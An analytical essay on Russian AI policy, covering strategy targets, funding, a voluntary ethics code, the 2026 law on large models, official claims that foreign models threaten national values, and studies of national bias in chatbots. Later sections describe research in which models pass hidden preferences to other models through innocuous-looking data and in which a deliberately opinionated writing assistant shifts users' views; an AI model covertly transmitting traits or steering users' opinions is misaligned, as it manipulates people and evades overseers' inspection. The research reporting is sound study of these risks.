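The larger problem is that these figures measure activity, and a country can publish 165 good articles and still be unable to train a competitive model. Officials have sometimes treated publications as evidence of that ability. The indicators for the federal AI project from 2021 to 2024, in a copy from the legal database ConsultantPlus, include a table headed as being about businesses and citizens using products based mainly on Russian AI, but its first indicator is the number of papers that Russian specialists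 publish at conferences. Sber's 2024 plan for AI development likewise provided for educational programmes and hackathons alongside algorithms and hardware, according to Daryo (2024), a news site in Uzbekistan.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that shortages of investment, equipment and staff could defeat the revised strategy. Russian officials have come close to agreeing. In 2026 the economy ministry's innovation department summed up the country's position in a presentation on coordinating AI research. Russia has no chips of its own and has trouble importing them, it says, so the pace of its discoveries lags behind the rest of the world. The number of AI scientists has more than doubled but is still extremely small beside those of the ten main competitors, and most of the top conferences restrict access for Russians. So even the papers are becoming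 harder to count on.

The ministry ranks only the United States and China as leading countries. It puts Russia in a second group, with India, the European Union, Japan and others, which have AI of their own and are trying to catch up. Mishustin had claimed in February 2024 that Russia was one of the world's three leaders in digital technology. The ministry's version is more credible, partly because its officials had little reason to boast when explaining to specialists why Russia needs foreign partners.

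The same presentation comes closest to an official answer to foreign critics. It dismisses world AI rankings as not objective and calls for Russia to develop its own. Existing rankings do have faults, and many reward the same kind of activity that Russian ministries count. But Russian rankings would be no more convincing if the government set both the targets and the criteria for judging whether it had met them.

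### Who runs the policy, and who pays

Sber led the drafting of the 2019 strategy. That summer, shortly before Putin approved the strategy, Sber also signed an agreement with the government to develop AI as a high-technology field, according to *Искусственный интеллект в России* (Gokhberg et al., 2025), a study from the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow. Relying on Sber was practical because few ministries had people who understood the technology. It also let a company that would sell AI to the state help set the state's goals for AI, even though the strategy makes fair competition a binding principle.

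The main instrument was the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which the government approved in 2021. Its budget was 24.1 billion roubles, about 260 million dollars at the 2024 exchange rate, plus 5.1 billion from other sources, according to the *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal. For 2024 alone, Mishustin announced a little over 5 billion roubles of support for AI. These sums are small for a policy that aims at trillions, so the result depends on companies. The Sber plan, as Daryo describes it, also relied on outside investors, who would have to pay all but 33 billion of the nearly 146 billion roubles it was to cost by 2030.

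Companies may not adopt AI as the strategies intend. Gokhberg and colleagues found that demand for AI came mainly from large businesses. They attributed this to high prices, a lack of staff, and organisations that had not finished basic digitisation.

The federal project ended in 2024, along with the wider digital economy programme it belonged to. AI policy then moved into a new national project to 2030, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State". Grigorenko, whom the portal lists as the old project's curator, also has an "operational headquarters" for AI. The portal's *Operational headquarters* page lists the headquarters' achievements, including an updated strategy, an award for scientists and entrepreneurs, a first "intellectual maturity index", a ranking of universities and an experiment in spreading AI through the economy. The experiment is the only item listed that concerns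 people using AI.

These arrangements did not satisfy Putin, who asked for a new coordinating body in November 2025 and created the presidential commission in February 2026. In between, on 3 January, he issued instructions based on his AI Journey speech. Two of them concern research, according to the economy ministry's presentation. One is about using the results of a "foresight" exercise, in which the ministry consulted 270 scientists from 36 countries about where AI research is going. The other is about cooperation with individual foreign states. The research programme still includes strong AI, but in a more cautious form. Seven research centres that opened in 2025 work on the five directions that came out of the exercise, one of which is "elements" of strong AI.

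On 10 April 2026 Putin held a meeting on AI in the Kremlin. *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he would set up a committee, but the commission had already existed for six weeks, and www1.ru correctly described it as already in place. The new topics at the meeting were financing and deadlines. Putin told the government to design a way for the state, private business and state corporations to finance AI together, drawing on the defence sector, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development*. He also asked for a national plan to bring AI into every key sector by 2030, which was much the same plan he had requested five months earlier.

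### A strategy to 2036

At AI Journey in November 2026, Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy, with a horizon of 2036, and approving "a national action plan in this sphere", according to *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026). He wanted the update to follow his revised maxim that owning the newest AI is not enough. He had first asked for a national plan a year earlier and was still asking officials to approve one.

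If the new strategy follows Putin's argument, its targets should shift from a country's resources, such as graduates and supercomputers, to what organisations achieve with AI. They could measure how much more a factory produces or how much sooner a patient gets a diagnosis. Data on these results is harder to collect, and the targets would be harder to exceed by a wide margin.

The timing is reasonable, since the next revision is due in February 2027 under the three-year rule of 2019. But a longer horizon would also let the government replace its 2030 targets before anyone has to account for them. The previous revision had that effect, because Putin signed it in 2024, the year Russia was supposed to have processors as good as any in the world.

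## Which rules bind Russian AI developers?

Russia's AI strategies set targets for ministries and state companies but require very little of private developers. For almost five years, the main national document on how developers should behave was a voluntary ethics code. In July 2026, Putin signed the country's first law on large AI models, which is much milder than the draft the digital ministry had published in March. The law puts few duties on developers and lets the government decide later where Russians must stop using foreign models.

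### The voluntary code

The AI Alliance, an association of big companies, wrote the ethics code. Its members signed it on 26 October 2021, along with other companies and research organisations. According to the AI Alliance, the members were Sber, Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the internet company VK, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund. Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the presidential administration, attended the forum where they signed. The November 2024 register of signatories lists well over a hundred organisations, and another 33 from 22 countries joined in 2025, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*.

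The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023, English edition) applies only to civilian AI and only to questions that legislation does not already settle, so its scope narrows as new laws settle more of them. Signatories should ensure "comprehensive human supervision" of any AI system, for example by recording important human decisions. People should be able to cancel a system's socially or legally significant decisions "where it is reasonably applicable". A person or company must always be responsible for the consequences of what a system does.

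The disclosure clause is weaker. It only encourages signatories to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and only where human rights or critical areas of life are involved. A shop could use a chatbot without telling its customers and still comply with the code.

The code's wording on risk is broad: "Risk-level assessment shall take into account both known and possible risks". Signatories should also consider how likely a threat is and how large it could become in the short and long term. A developer who feared a catastrophe could cite that clause, but it does not require other developers to look for catastrophic risks. For critical applications, the code encourages an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, as long as this does not harm the system's performance or reveal the developer's trade secrets.

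The code comes closest to addressing loss of human control in a clause headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Many arguments about how people might lose control of AI start from this idea, but the two sentences under the heading do not mention it. The first encourages signatories to cooperate in finding out how developers might design "general" AI and in preventing "possible threats" from it, without naming any. The second says that the use of such AI should be under state control. The drafters evidently knew of recursive self-improvement, but the clause does not address the possibility that a system might escape the state's control too.

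### How the signatories police themselves

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, and these officers elect a commission of at least seven people, balanced between business on one side and research and public organisations on the other. According to the commission's rules, it meets at least once a quarter, decides by simple majority and can ask signatories for information. The AI Alliance runs its secretariat. If an ethics officer repeatedly fails to supply information without good reason, the secretariat may ask the company to appoint someone else.

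A signatory that breaks the code can lose its place on the public register. The commission proposes the removal to a supervisory council of officials, companies, experts and religious representatives. The rules do not provide for fines, or for compensation to anyone a system has harmed. Removal could still put a company at a disadvantage, because the code allows the state to consider membership when deciding whom to support.

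The commission is not allowed to examine how ministries, parliament, courts, regulators or the central bank follow the code. Companies therefore supervise only one another, and the largest of them provide the commission's staff. This can spread good habits, but it is a poor way to stop a powerful member from breaking the code for profit.

### From the March draft to the July law

The digital ministry published its draft of a binding law on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to KKMP. The draft was much broader than the law that followed. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the draft as covering the entire AI market. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and a class of "trusted"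 models would have undergone federal security checks. The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, thought the draft aimed to restrict or ban Russians' access to foreign models, and put this at the top of its April newsletter (HRF, 2026).

The presidential council on civil legislation, which advises Putin on the quality of draft laws, criticised the draft AI law, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the government dropped restrictions on the data developers could use for training. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the changes to objections from business.

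By 22 June officials had cut the bill to 13 articles and limited it to models with more than a billion parameters, ServerNews reported, citing Kommersant. Izvestia reported in a headline the same day that Russia would not ban foreign neural networks. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the bill no longer required AI content to be labelled, and that the government had put off the rules on copyright, liability, data centres and "cross-border" models. Copyright provisions soon returned in the final law, which lets developers with officially recognised Russian models train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they bought a legal copy or the work is openly available.

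The bill reached parliament on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it at first reading on 7 July and at the second and third readings the next day. The upper house approved it on 17 July and Putin signed it on 26 July, Vesti reported. It is now Federal Law 243-FZ. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and most of the provisions that matter to developers will take effect on 1 March 2027.

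The stricter draft may still be under consideration. The law firm Firm.One still cites it as a bill in progress in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), published nine days after the Duma vote. Some of the draft's provisions could return in a second law.

### Sovereign and national models

The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters that do intellectual work at a human level or better and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. The billion-parameter threshold is low, since models of about that size can run on a phone. The definition assumes that a human sets the model's goals. The law's separate definition of AI includes the ability to improve its own functions independently, but the law imposes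 no duty related to that ability.

Two kinds of model can receive official status and state support. A sovereign model is one that a Russian company developed entirely and could reproduce, including the training, with its own resources. A national model may contain foreign components if those components have an open licence. Both must run in data centres in Russia owned by Russian companies. Both must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", because officials believe that foreign models carry foreign values. The law does not include the "trusted" class that appeared in the spring drafts.

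According to Firm.One, the Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, must also control more than half of the votes in the developer.

As Firm.One summarises the law, a model counts as sovereign if its developer can repeat the whole process itself, and imported chips do not rule that out. Politicians have described a stricter standard. Anton Tkachev, a Duma deputy, told the defence ministry's television channel Zvezda that a sovereign model is one with a Russian residence permit, in which every component is Russian, from the hardware to the "brains". No model could meet that standard, because Russia, as the economy ministry admits, has no chips of its own.

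Developers of sovereign and national models have three main duties. They must take measures to ensure the model's *bezopasnost* (safety or security), write rules for its use, updating and withdrawal, and keep technical documentation detailed enough to assess whether the model is safe to use. In return, they may receive money, property, guarantees and a role in drafting ethical rules for AI.

These duties are reasonable, but they fall only on developers who want official status. A company that trains a large model without applying for status must make it possible to label generated audio, video and images, and must tell users who owns the output, but it has few other obligations under this law. Lawmakers have therefore tied the safety duties to state support rather than to how capable or dangerous a model is. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (sl.legal, 2026) points out that developers will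 face liability for violations, but that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

### What a bank would have to do

Suppose a Russian bank wants a language model to draft answers to customers' letters. For now it may use any model, including a foreign one. If it sends the letters to a foreign online chatbot, the personal data in them may count as a cross-border transfer, which the bank must report to Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. The bank must also first collect the data in a database inside Russia. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise companies not to put any personal data into AI systems. The bank can avoid the transfer by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, adapting it and running it on its own servers in Russia.

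On 1 March 2027 the government gains the power to name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bank's position would then depend on whether the government named systems like its own:

| The bank's choice | Now | If the government names the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chatbot over the internet | Legal, subject to the rules on personal data | Illegal |
| Foreign open-weight model on servers in Russia | Legal | Legal until 1 September 2032 if the bank already used it on 1 March 2027; otherwise it needs national status |
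| Russian model such as GigaChat | Legal | Legal if the model has sovereign or national status |

The transition period gives a bank that expects to be on the government's list a good reason to install a foreign open-weight model before March, because it could then keep the model for five and a half years.

A bank that comes later could apply for national status for its adapted model. The law counts a company that modifies a model as a developer and requires only an open licence for the foreign parts. But the government will define the essential characteristics of a national model, and www1.ru reports that the key development must be Russian, so a few weeks of extra training on bank letters may not qualify. A strict reading would push banks towards the few Russian companies that train models from scratch, including Sber, their largest competitor. A foreign-owned bank could not apply and would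 have to use someone else's model.

Ministries have less freedom, because the bill's explanatory note lists state information systems as the main place where Russian models would be compulsory. Prime Minister Mishustin also wants public bodies to have access to AI without building their own computing capacity, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. An ordinary ministry will therefore probably rent a Russian model, whatever its preference.

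### Defence, security and the rest of the state

The security services may get different rules. The news agency Moskva, citing the final text, reported that other federal laws or acts of the president can set special terms for large models in defence, state security, covert police work and public order. The law allows these terms to be looser or stricter than the general ones, so it does not give a blanket exemption, but the president can set them without a vote in parliament.

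The list also extends well beyond soldiers and police to money laundering, natural disasters, diplomacy and "state administration", a phrase that could cover almost anything a ministry does. The ethics code does not fill the gap, because it excludes military AI and its commission may not examine state bodies.

### How strict the rules should be

Supporters of compulsory Russian models worry about dependence on foreign technology. Mishustin argued in October 2026 that the leading countries restrict the transfer of AI technology and so make other states' dependence permanent. He said the government would require Russian models in some cases in critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields, and would give businesses time to prepare. He said other companies should switch too, but "the choice remains with them". The risk of dependence is a good argument for requiring Russian models in power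 stations, where a sudden loss of access could be dangerous, but a much weaker one for office work, where a company could usually replace a foreign chatbot that stopped working.

The economy ministry has argued bluntly against strict rules. In its 2026 presentation on AI research, it lists control of AI among Russia's internal problems. It complains that research is being slowed by proposals for compulsory certification of every model and for a 70-day approval process before foreigners can take part in Russian AI research. The ministry coordinates AI research centres and promotes their interests, so it is well placed to notice such delays but also has a reason to want lighter controls. Certification could still be worth some delay if it caught dangerous models, but the ministry does not consider that benefit in the presentation.

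Putin joined the critics of strict rules at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to Life.ru, a news site that the digital ministry helps to fund, he urged Russia "not to introduce excessive bans, not to try to block technologies", and said that blocking them was obviously impossible. He preferred to support AI in the national interest.

His position is less liberal than that quotation. In the same speech he said Russia must set its own requirements for its models and called for limits on AI agents. He had also signed the law that lets the government exclude foreign models from whole fields. He rejected only a general ban, which the government had already given up by June.

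Sber and Yandex have reasons to want both less regulation and more. Testing and certification would cost them money, and the code their association wrote shows that they preferred recommendations enforced by the signatories. A rule that forced other companies to use Russian models would bring them customers. But Firm.One warns that state support and reserved markets could lead the competition authority to treat the developers of sovereign and national models as dominant companies. They would then risk breaking competition law if they refused access to their data without good reason or offered some customers worse terms than others.

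The opponents of strict rules have mostly won on the text of the law. The dispute is now over the lists and criteria that the government must write, which need no vote in parliament. Grigorenko's subcommittee is responsible for the criteria for Russian models. Gref, whose bank stands to gain from strict criteria, sits on the presidential commission above it.

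## Why do officials call foreign AI a threat to Russian values?

Under the law of July 2026, a Russian model that seeks official status must pass a check on its values as well as its origin. No official seems to have written down the whole argument for such a check, but it can be put together from Putin's speeches:

1. A language model absorbs values from its training data and from the people who build it.
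2. Users take in those values without noticing.
3. A state whose citizens rely on foreign models therefore loses control over how they see the world.

In 2023 Putin complained about what Western models leave out. In 2025 he warned that models can sway whole countries, and in 2026 he said that scientists had confirmed his fears.

### From missing books to a "value code"

At the AI Journey conference in November 2023, Putin complained that foreign AI could leave Russia out. He said that when a machine gets a creative task, "it solves it using only English-language data", because that suits the developer. An algorithm could therefore indicate to the machine that Russian culture, science, music and literature "simply do not exist", as translated in LBC's *Vladimir Putin to boost AI work in Russia*. He described many systems as "trained on Western data for the Western market", according to The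 Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023). At this stage he mostly blamed commercial convenience, though he also said that AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic", as the American newspaper Daily Journal reported.

His remedy in 2023 was fairly broad-minded. According to the summary in Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he wanted Russian models to draw on the wisdom of all civilisations and warned that developers could erase other cultures in the same way. For ethical guidance, he recommended Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, and the Soviet science-fiction writers Alexander Belyayev and Ivan Yefremov.

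He exaggerated. Many developers train their models on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web in which Russian has usually been the second most common language, with roughly 6 per cent of pages compared with 40-odd per cent for English. Western models had therefore been trained on a great deal of Russian text by 2023. He could more fairly have complained that their training data contained several times as much English, and that the people who tuned their answers mostly worked in America.

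In December 2024, Putin turned his attention from the data to the developers. In a speech published by the President of Russia, he said that humans still set the principles of AI, "at least for the time being", and that their values, history and national interests guide them. He wanted Russian work on AI to draw on the country's philosophers and its secular and religious thinkers, as well as its mathematicians. He also asked for algorithms that are "clear, open, and unbiased" and respect each civilisation's traditions. Those two demands are hard to meet together, because a system designed around one civilisation's traditions will look biased to people from others.

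In October 2025 he told a congress of the Russian Geographical Society that copying Western technology would bring "technological and ideological dependence", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Bets on Sovereign AI to Guard Culture From Western Digital Influence*. The outlet has links to the Ukrainian government, but it attributes the remarks to RIA Novosti and the Kremlin's transcript.

A month later, in the speech that introduced "value sovereignty", Putin added that models produce enormous amounts of new material. He said they can therefore influence people's outlook and end up shaping "the semantic space of entire countries", in the wording of TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. If he is right, a foreign model can affect even Russians who never use a chatbot, because they read articles, adverts and school essays that other people wrote with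 one.

By November 2026 he was saying that a model trained on someone else's values "imperceptibly" suggests those values to millions of people and shapes their consciousness and "value code", according to RIA Novosti. His word for such values, *chuzhie*, means "someone else's" or "alien". It applies to Chinese models as well as American ones, whereas in 2023 he had complained specifically about the West.

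His aim had also grown. In 2023 he had asked for Russian culture to be included. Three years later he said Russia must preserve its identity and also prove "the advantage of our value orientations", according to Kommersant. He called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

### An older doctrine

Most of this concern predates officials' interest in AI. In Western countries, "cybersecurity" usually means protecting computers and networks from intruders. The Russian term "information security" also covers protecting people from harmful content, and has since before most Russians were online. The information security doctrine that Putin approved in September 2000, his first year as president, lists mass culture based on values contrary to those of Russian society as a threat to the country's spiritual life. The doctrine that replaced it in December 2016 warns that outsiders are putting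 growing informational pressure on Russians, especially the young, to erode their traditional values.

Security officials developed the theme. In June 2020 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, wrote an article for Rossiyskaya Gazeta asking whether Russia needed "universal" values. He accused Western governments of presenting their own values as universal and using them to weaken Russia's. A year later the national security strategy warned that "Westernisation" could cost Russia its "cultural sovereignty". Putin's later phrases, "worldview sovereignty" and "value sovereignty", closely resemble that term.

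The list of values that officials want to protect comes from a decree Putin signed on 9 November 2022, nine months into the war. The culture ministry had published a draft that January but withdrew it for revision after loud protests from actors, directors and writers. The final decree names 17 traditional values, among them life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples.

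Putin's decree lists values few people would object to, such as mercy and dignity, but its definition of a "destructive ideology" is more consequential. The definition includes selfishness and immorality, but also denying Russia's positive contribution to world history and promoting "non-traditional sexual relations". The decree blames the United States, other unfriendly states, transnational corporations and some people inside Russia for spreading this ideology. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after Putin signed the decree, so it cannot have been written with such chatbots in mind. But officials already had a list of values, a description of the enemy and a suspicion of foreign technology companies, so they only had to add chatbots to the list of dangers.

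The other precedent is the "sovereign internet" law of May 2019. Its sponsors argued that Russia's part of the internet had to keep working if foreigners cut it off, the same fear Putin expressed when he spoke of a button that stops everything. The law obliged internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that can inspect and filter traffic. No foreign government has cut Russia off, and the authorities have used the equipment mainly to limit what Russians can read. The communications regulator used it to slow down Twitter in March 2021 and has since restricted access to other foreign platforms.

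### A complaint about a Russian model

Putin has given only general examples, without naming a model or quoting an answer that offended him. Members of parliament have been more specific, though the best-known case concerned a Russian product. In April 2023 Sergei Mironov, who leads the party A Just Russia – For Truth in the Duma, asked the prosecutor general to examine Kandinsky 2.1, Sber's image generator. He complained that it drew Ukrainian flags when users typed that Crimea or the Donbas was Russian, and that it portrayed Russia negatively.

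The incident partly supports the official argument. Sber's engineers had trained Kandinsky largely on pictures and captions from the global internet, where the phrase "Crimea is Russia" often appears next to a Ukrainian flag because people are arguing about it. A Russian company can therefore unintentionally build a model that reflects other people's associations.

But Mironov wanted prosecutors to look into a picture because it contradicted Russia's position on a border, not because he was defending Chekhov. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed the Donbas in 2022, and most governments recognise neither annexation. In a complaint like this, "Russian values" means the government's political claims, and even a model made in Moscow by a state-controlled bank can be accused of violating them.

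### Archives for the machines

The official remedy is to train Russian models on more Russian material. In his latest speech, Putin urged authorities at every level and scientific, artistic and cultural institutions to digitise more of their holdings for training, Kommersant reported. A library, for example, would scan its books and papers, convert the images to text with software, correct the errors and send the text to developers. Books printed before 1918 need an extra step because the Bolsheviks reformed Russian spelling that year.

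So far Putin has given orders only about science. According to the magazine Profile, his instructions of September 2026 provide for collecting scientific and technical information centrally to train large Russian models. They also give the government until 1 March 2027 to arrange for scientists to use Russian models in their research. The request to museums, theatres and archives has been made only in a speech.

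Digitising archives is sensible. Most of their material has never been online, so developers have not been able to use it. Digitising it could help most with Russia's smaller languages, such as Chuvash and Tuvan, which have little text on the web. The National Library of Norway digitised its collection and used it to train Norwegian language models, and it has not been accused of indoctrination.

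It is less clear that archives would give a model the right values. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In a second stage, often called alignment, people teach it how to respond by writing or grading sample answers. A Russian study that Profile reported in August 2026 found that models pick up the values of the people who train them, especially during alignment. It also found that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does. If the study is right, a museum's scans will improve a model's knowledge of Russia, but the small group of people who grade its answers will decide what it treats as good or bad.

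Parts of Russian culture also conflict with the decree. Tolstoy, the first writer on Putin's list, spent his last decades condemning patriotism and military service, and the Orthodox Church excommunicated him in 1901. Soviet officials removed Yefremov's novel *The Bull's Hour* from libraries because they saw their own system in its portrait of a tyranny. A model that faithfully reflected these two writers' values would serve the Russian state poorly. Someone would have to choose which parts of the archive count as traditional, or correct the model afterwards.

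### How well the argument holds up

Models plausibly carry some of their makers' values, and researchers have tested this in several countries. The argument that users then absorb those values is weaker, and Putin chose the wrong evidence for it.

According to Vesti, he said that science had this year confirmed what people had previously felt intuitively. Life.ru reported that the research concerned "subliminal learning", in which one model passes its preferences to another of similar design through training data. The description fits an experiment that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first published in July 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12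 per cent. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

That result is strange and important, but it is about models. The preference passes between them because they begin as near-identical copies. People are not copies of a language model, so reading the same lists of numbers would not give them the preference. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported Putin's claim that models influence one another and also influence people, but did not ask how he got from the first to the second.

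The experiment does matter to Russian developers. A company that adapts a foreign open-weight model and trains it on text written by another copy of the same model could import traits that no censor would find by reading the text. The July law lets models with foreign components qualify as "national". If officials took the research seriously, they would test how such models behave as well as counting the Russian books in their training data.

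There is better evidence for Putin's claim about users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's opinion, and so did their answers to a survey immediately afterwards. But few people have deep convictions about social media, and the survey came too soon to show whether the effect lasted. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI can lastingly change what someone believes about family, God or country.

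Even if users absorb values from foreign models, the state loses control only if that influence outweighs everything else. Russian children spend years in state schools with a state history textbook, and the state controls national television. Foreign models also come from countries that are each other's rivals, and there is no reason to expect an American and a Chinese chatbot to push Russians in the same direction.

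The conclusion also assumes that the state has the right to control citizens' outlook, which officials rarely defend. The Russian constitution suggests it does not, since Article 13 forbids any state or compulsory ideology and Article 29 bans censorship. Officials get around Article 13 by speaking of values rather than ideology. But a list of approved values, a list of destructive ideas and a test that products must pass together serve much the same purpose as an ideology.

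The argument also applies to Russia's own models. If unnoticed influence on millions of people is dangerous, it is also dangerous when Sber exercises it. On 1 October 2026, at the Valdai Club, a yearly forum on foreign policy, Putin warned of "digital totalitarianism", in which people submit to algorithms set up by others, Life.ru reported. That warning would also cover ordinary Russians who submit to algorithms set up by Sber's engineers. Russia's neighbours could make the same objection. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a paper by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes YandexGPT's attention to the languages of former Soviet countries as a sign that Moscow wants to keep its influence over what people there read and hear.

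### Bias or censorship

Much of Putin's complaint would sound ordinary from a politician in another country. In 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic because it feared for the language, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. In February 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, told a summit in Dubai that every country should own the production of its own intelligence, since AI codifies a nation's culture and history. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only models free of what he called "woke" ideology. The concern is worth taking seriously even if one distrusts Putin, because a few American companies make choices that affect how hundreds of millions of foreigners get their information, and those foreigners have no vote on those choices.

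Those who think he means it can also point to his restraint. He has rejected a general ban on foreign models, and the July law leaves private citizens free to use them. The theme appeared in official doctrine 22 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he did not make it up to justify a new law. State media also do not act as if they plan to get rid of foreign AI. Life.ru, which receives money from the digital ministry, illustrated an article about the danger of foreign AI with a picture its editors had made in ChatGPT.

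The claim that foreign AI threatens Russian values can be read as a defence of censorship, given what Russian law already forbids. A Russian can go to prison for contradicting the defence ministry about the war, and in November 2023 the supreme court banned an undefined "international LGBT movement" as extremist. A foreign chatbot will discuss both subjects with anyone who asks. The Daily Journal put Putin's 2023 speech in this context, alongside his crackdown on the opposition and his promotion of "traditional values" against Western influence. The authorities have used this kind of power before, through the sovereign internet. Russian ownership has not been enough to satisfy them either. GZERO Media reported in 2023 that Yandex was selling its Russian business after clashes with the censors, and that officials distrusted the company too much to give it a large part in their AI plans.

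There may also be a commercial motive. Russian developers have trouble competing on quality. Dubow (2023), in *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, largely blames Putin's own policies for this. If foreign models are seen as a threat to the nation's values, ministries and companies have a reason to choose a Russian one regardless of quality. Putin usually describes the threat at a conference run by a bank that sells Russian models.

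The worry about bias is reasonable, and officials may well share it sincerely, but they treat missing information and unwelcome facts as the same problem. More Russian data would improve a model that has no information about a major Russian composer. But an answer that describes what happened in February 2022 as an invasion is correct, and the only way to "fix" it is to make the model give a false answer or none. Critics of bias elsewhere mostly want models to include more information and represent more points of view, while under the 2022 decree an accurate answer can count as a foreign value if it reflects badly on Russia.

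The government has not yet written the criteria for the new values check, but they should show which fault officials care about more. The check could test whether a model can accurately answer questions about Russian literature, law and customs and explain how Russians disagree about them. Or it could prohibit a list of answers. Russian developers who risked losing state money would then have a strong reason to block more than the list required.

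## Do chatbots carry the values of the country that built them?

Chatbots partly reflect the values of the country that built them, but the link is weaker than Putin suggests when he warns that foreign models pass on foreign values. Researchers have put the same political questions to models from several countries and found that the answers vary with both the developer's home region and the language of the question. Models from the same country also often give different answers. Russian chatbots differ from the others mainly in which questions they refuse to answer.

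### Nineteen models, four thousand people

Models give unstable answers to direct questions about their opinions, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested them indirectly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other public figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Finally, they grouped the people under 61 labels, such as support for nationalisation, and averaged the scores for each label.

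Three of the models were Russian: GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr, a Russian adaptation of a French model. They described people labelled with anti-imperialism, nationalisation and Marxism more favourably than the other models did. They were also relatively favourable to both friends and critics of the United States, which is hard to interpret as a national outlook. Western models favoured people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Language had a separate effect, as questions in Russian produced answers more critical of the West.

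An average of three models is weak evidence about Russia, and the paper's main comparisons with margins of error are between American and Chinese models. The team also discarded answers about a person that did not match that person's Wikipedia summary, so if a Russian chatbot refused to discuss an opposition politician, the refusal did not affect its score. The American models also differed from one another, with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range.

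Some Russian scholars have made the official case in academic work. In *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, Baysha and Trofimov argue that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a West-centred view of the conflict with Ukraine. They analyse one report written by ChatGPT, which is enough to illustrate a bias but not to establish how common it is.

A larger Russian test, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), produced a result that fits the theory poorly. The researchers work mostly at Moscow institutes, and one works at Sber's AI division. They collected 109 historical events, wrote two opposing national views of each, and asked four models three times which view was correct. Sber's GigaChat-Max chose the American view over the Soviet one in 64 per cent of its answers, and over the Chinese one in 71 per cent. The American GPT-4o-mini did the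 same in 76 and 81 per cent respectively.

GigaChat's preference largely disappeared when the researchers labelled each view with its country. In disputes between the United States and China, its support for the American side fell from 71 to 14 per cent, and it called both views equally correct in 62 per cent of answers. It had apparently preferred the wording of the American arguments, and chose a side less often once the countries were named. The wording may have favoured one side by accident, because the team drafted some of the texts with other chatbots. A model's answers about the Korean War are also weak evidence of how it describes Putin.

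### Where a national leaning comes from

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the point in training at which a national leaning appears. They tested seven small open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, after the first stage of training and again after the second, alignment. They gave both versions of each model invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and measured which side each version was more likely to call justified.

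Six of the seven early versions were close to neutral. After the second stage, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China. With only seven developers, the overall pattern could be due to chance.

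None of the models was Russian, but the finding agrees with the Russian study that Profile reported, which also pointed to the second stage. If the finding holds generally, a model's values depend less on where its first version came from than on who finished it. A Russian company could then give a Chinese model a Russian outlook fairly cheaply.

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that even recent American models assessed statements about the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash evaluated 20 statements in 112 languages, producing 67,200 scores, or ten for each combination of model, statement and language.

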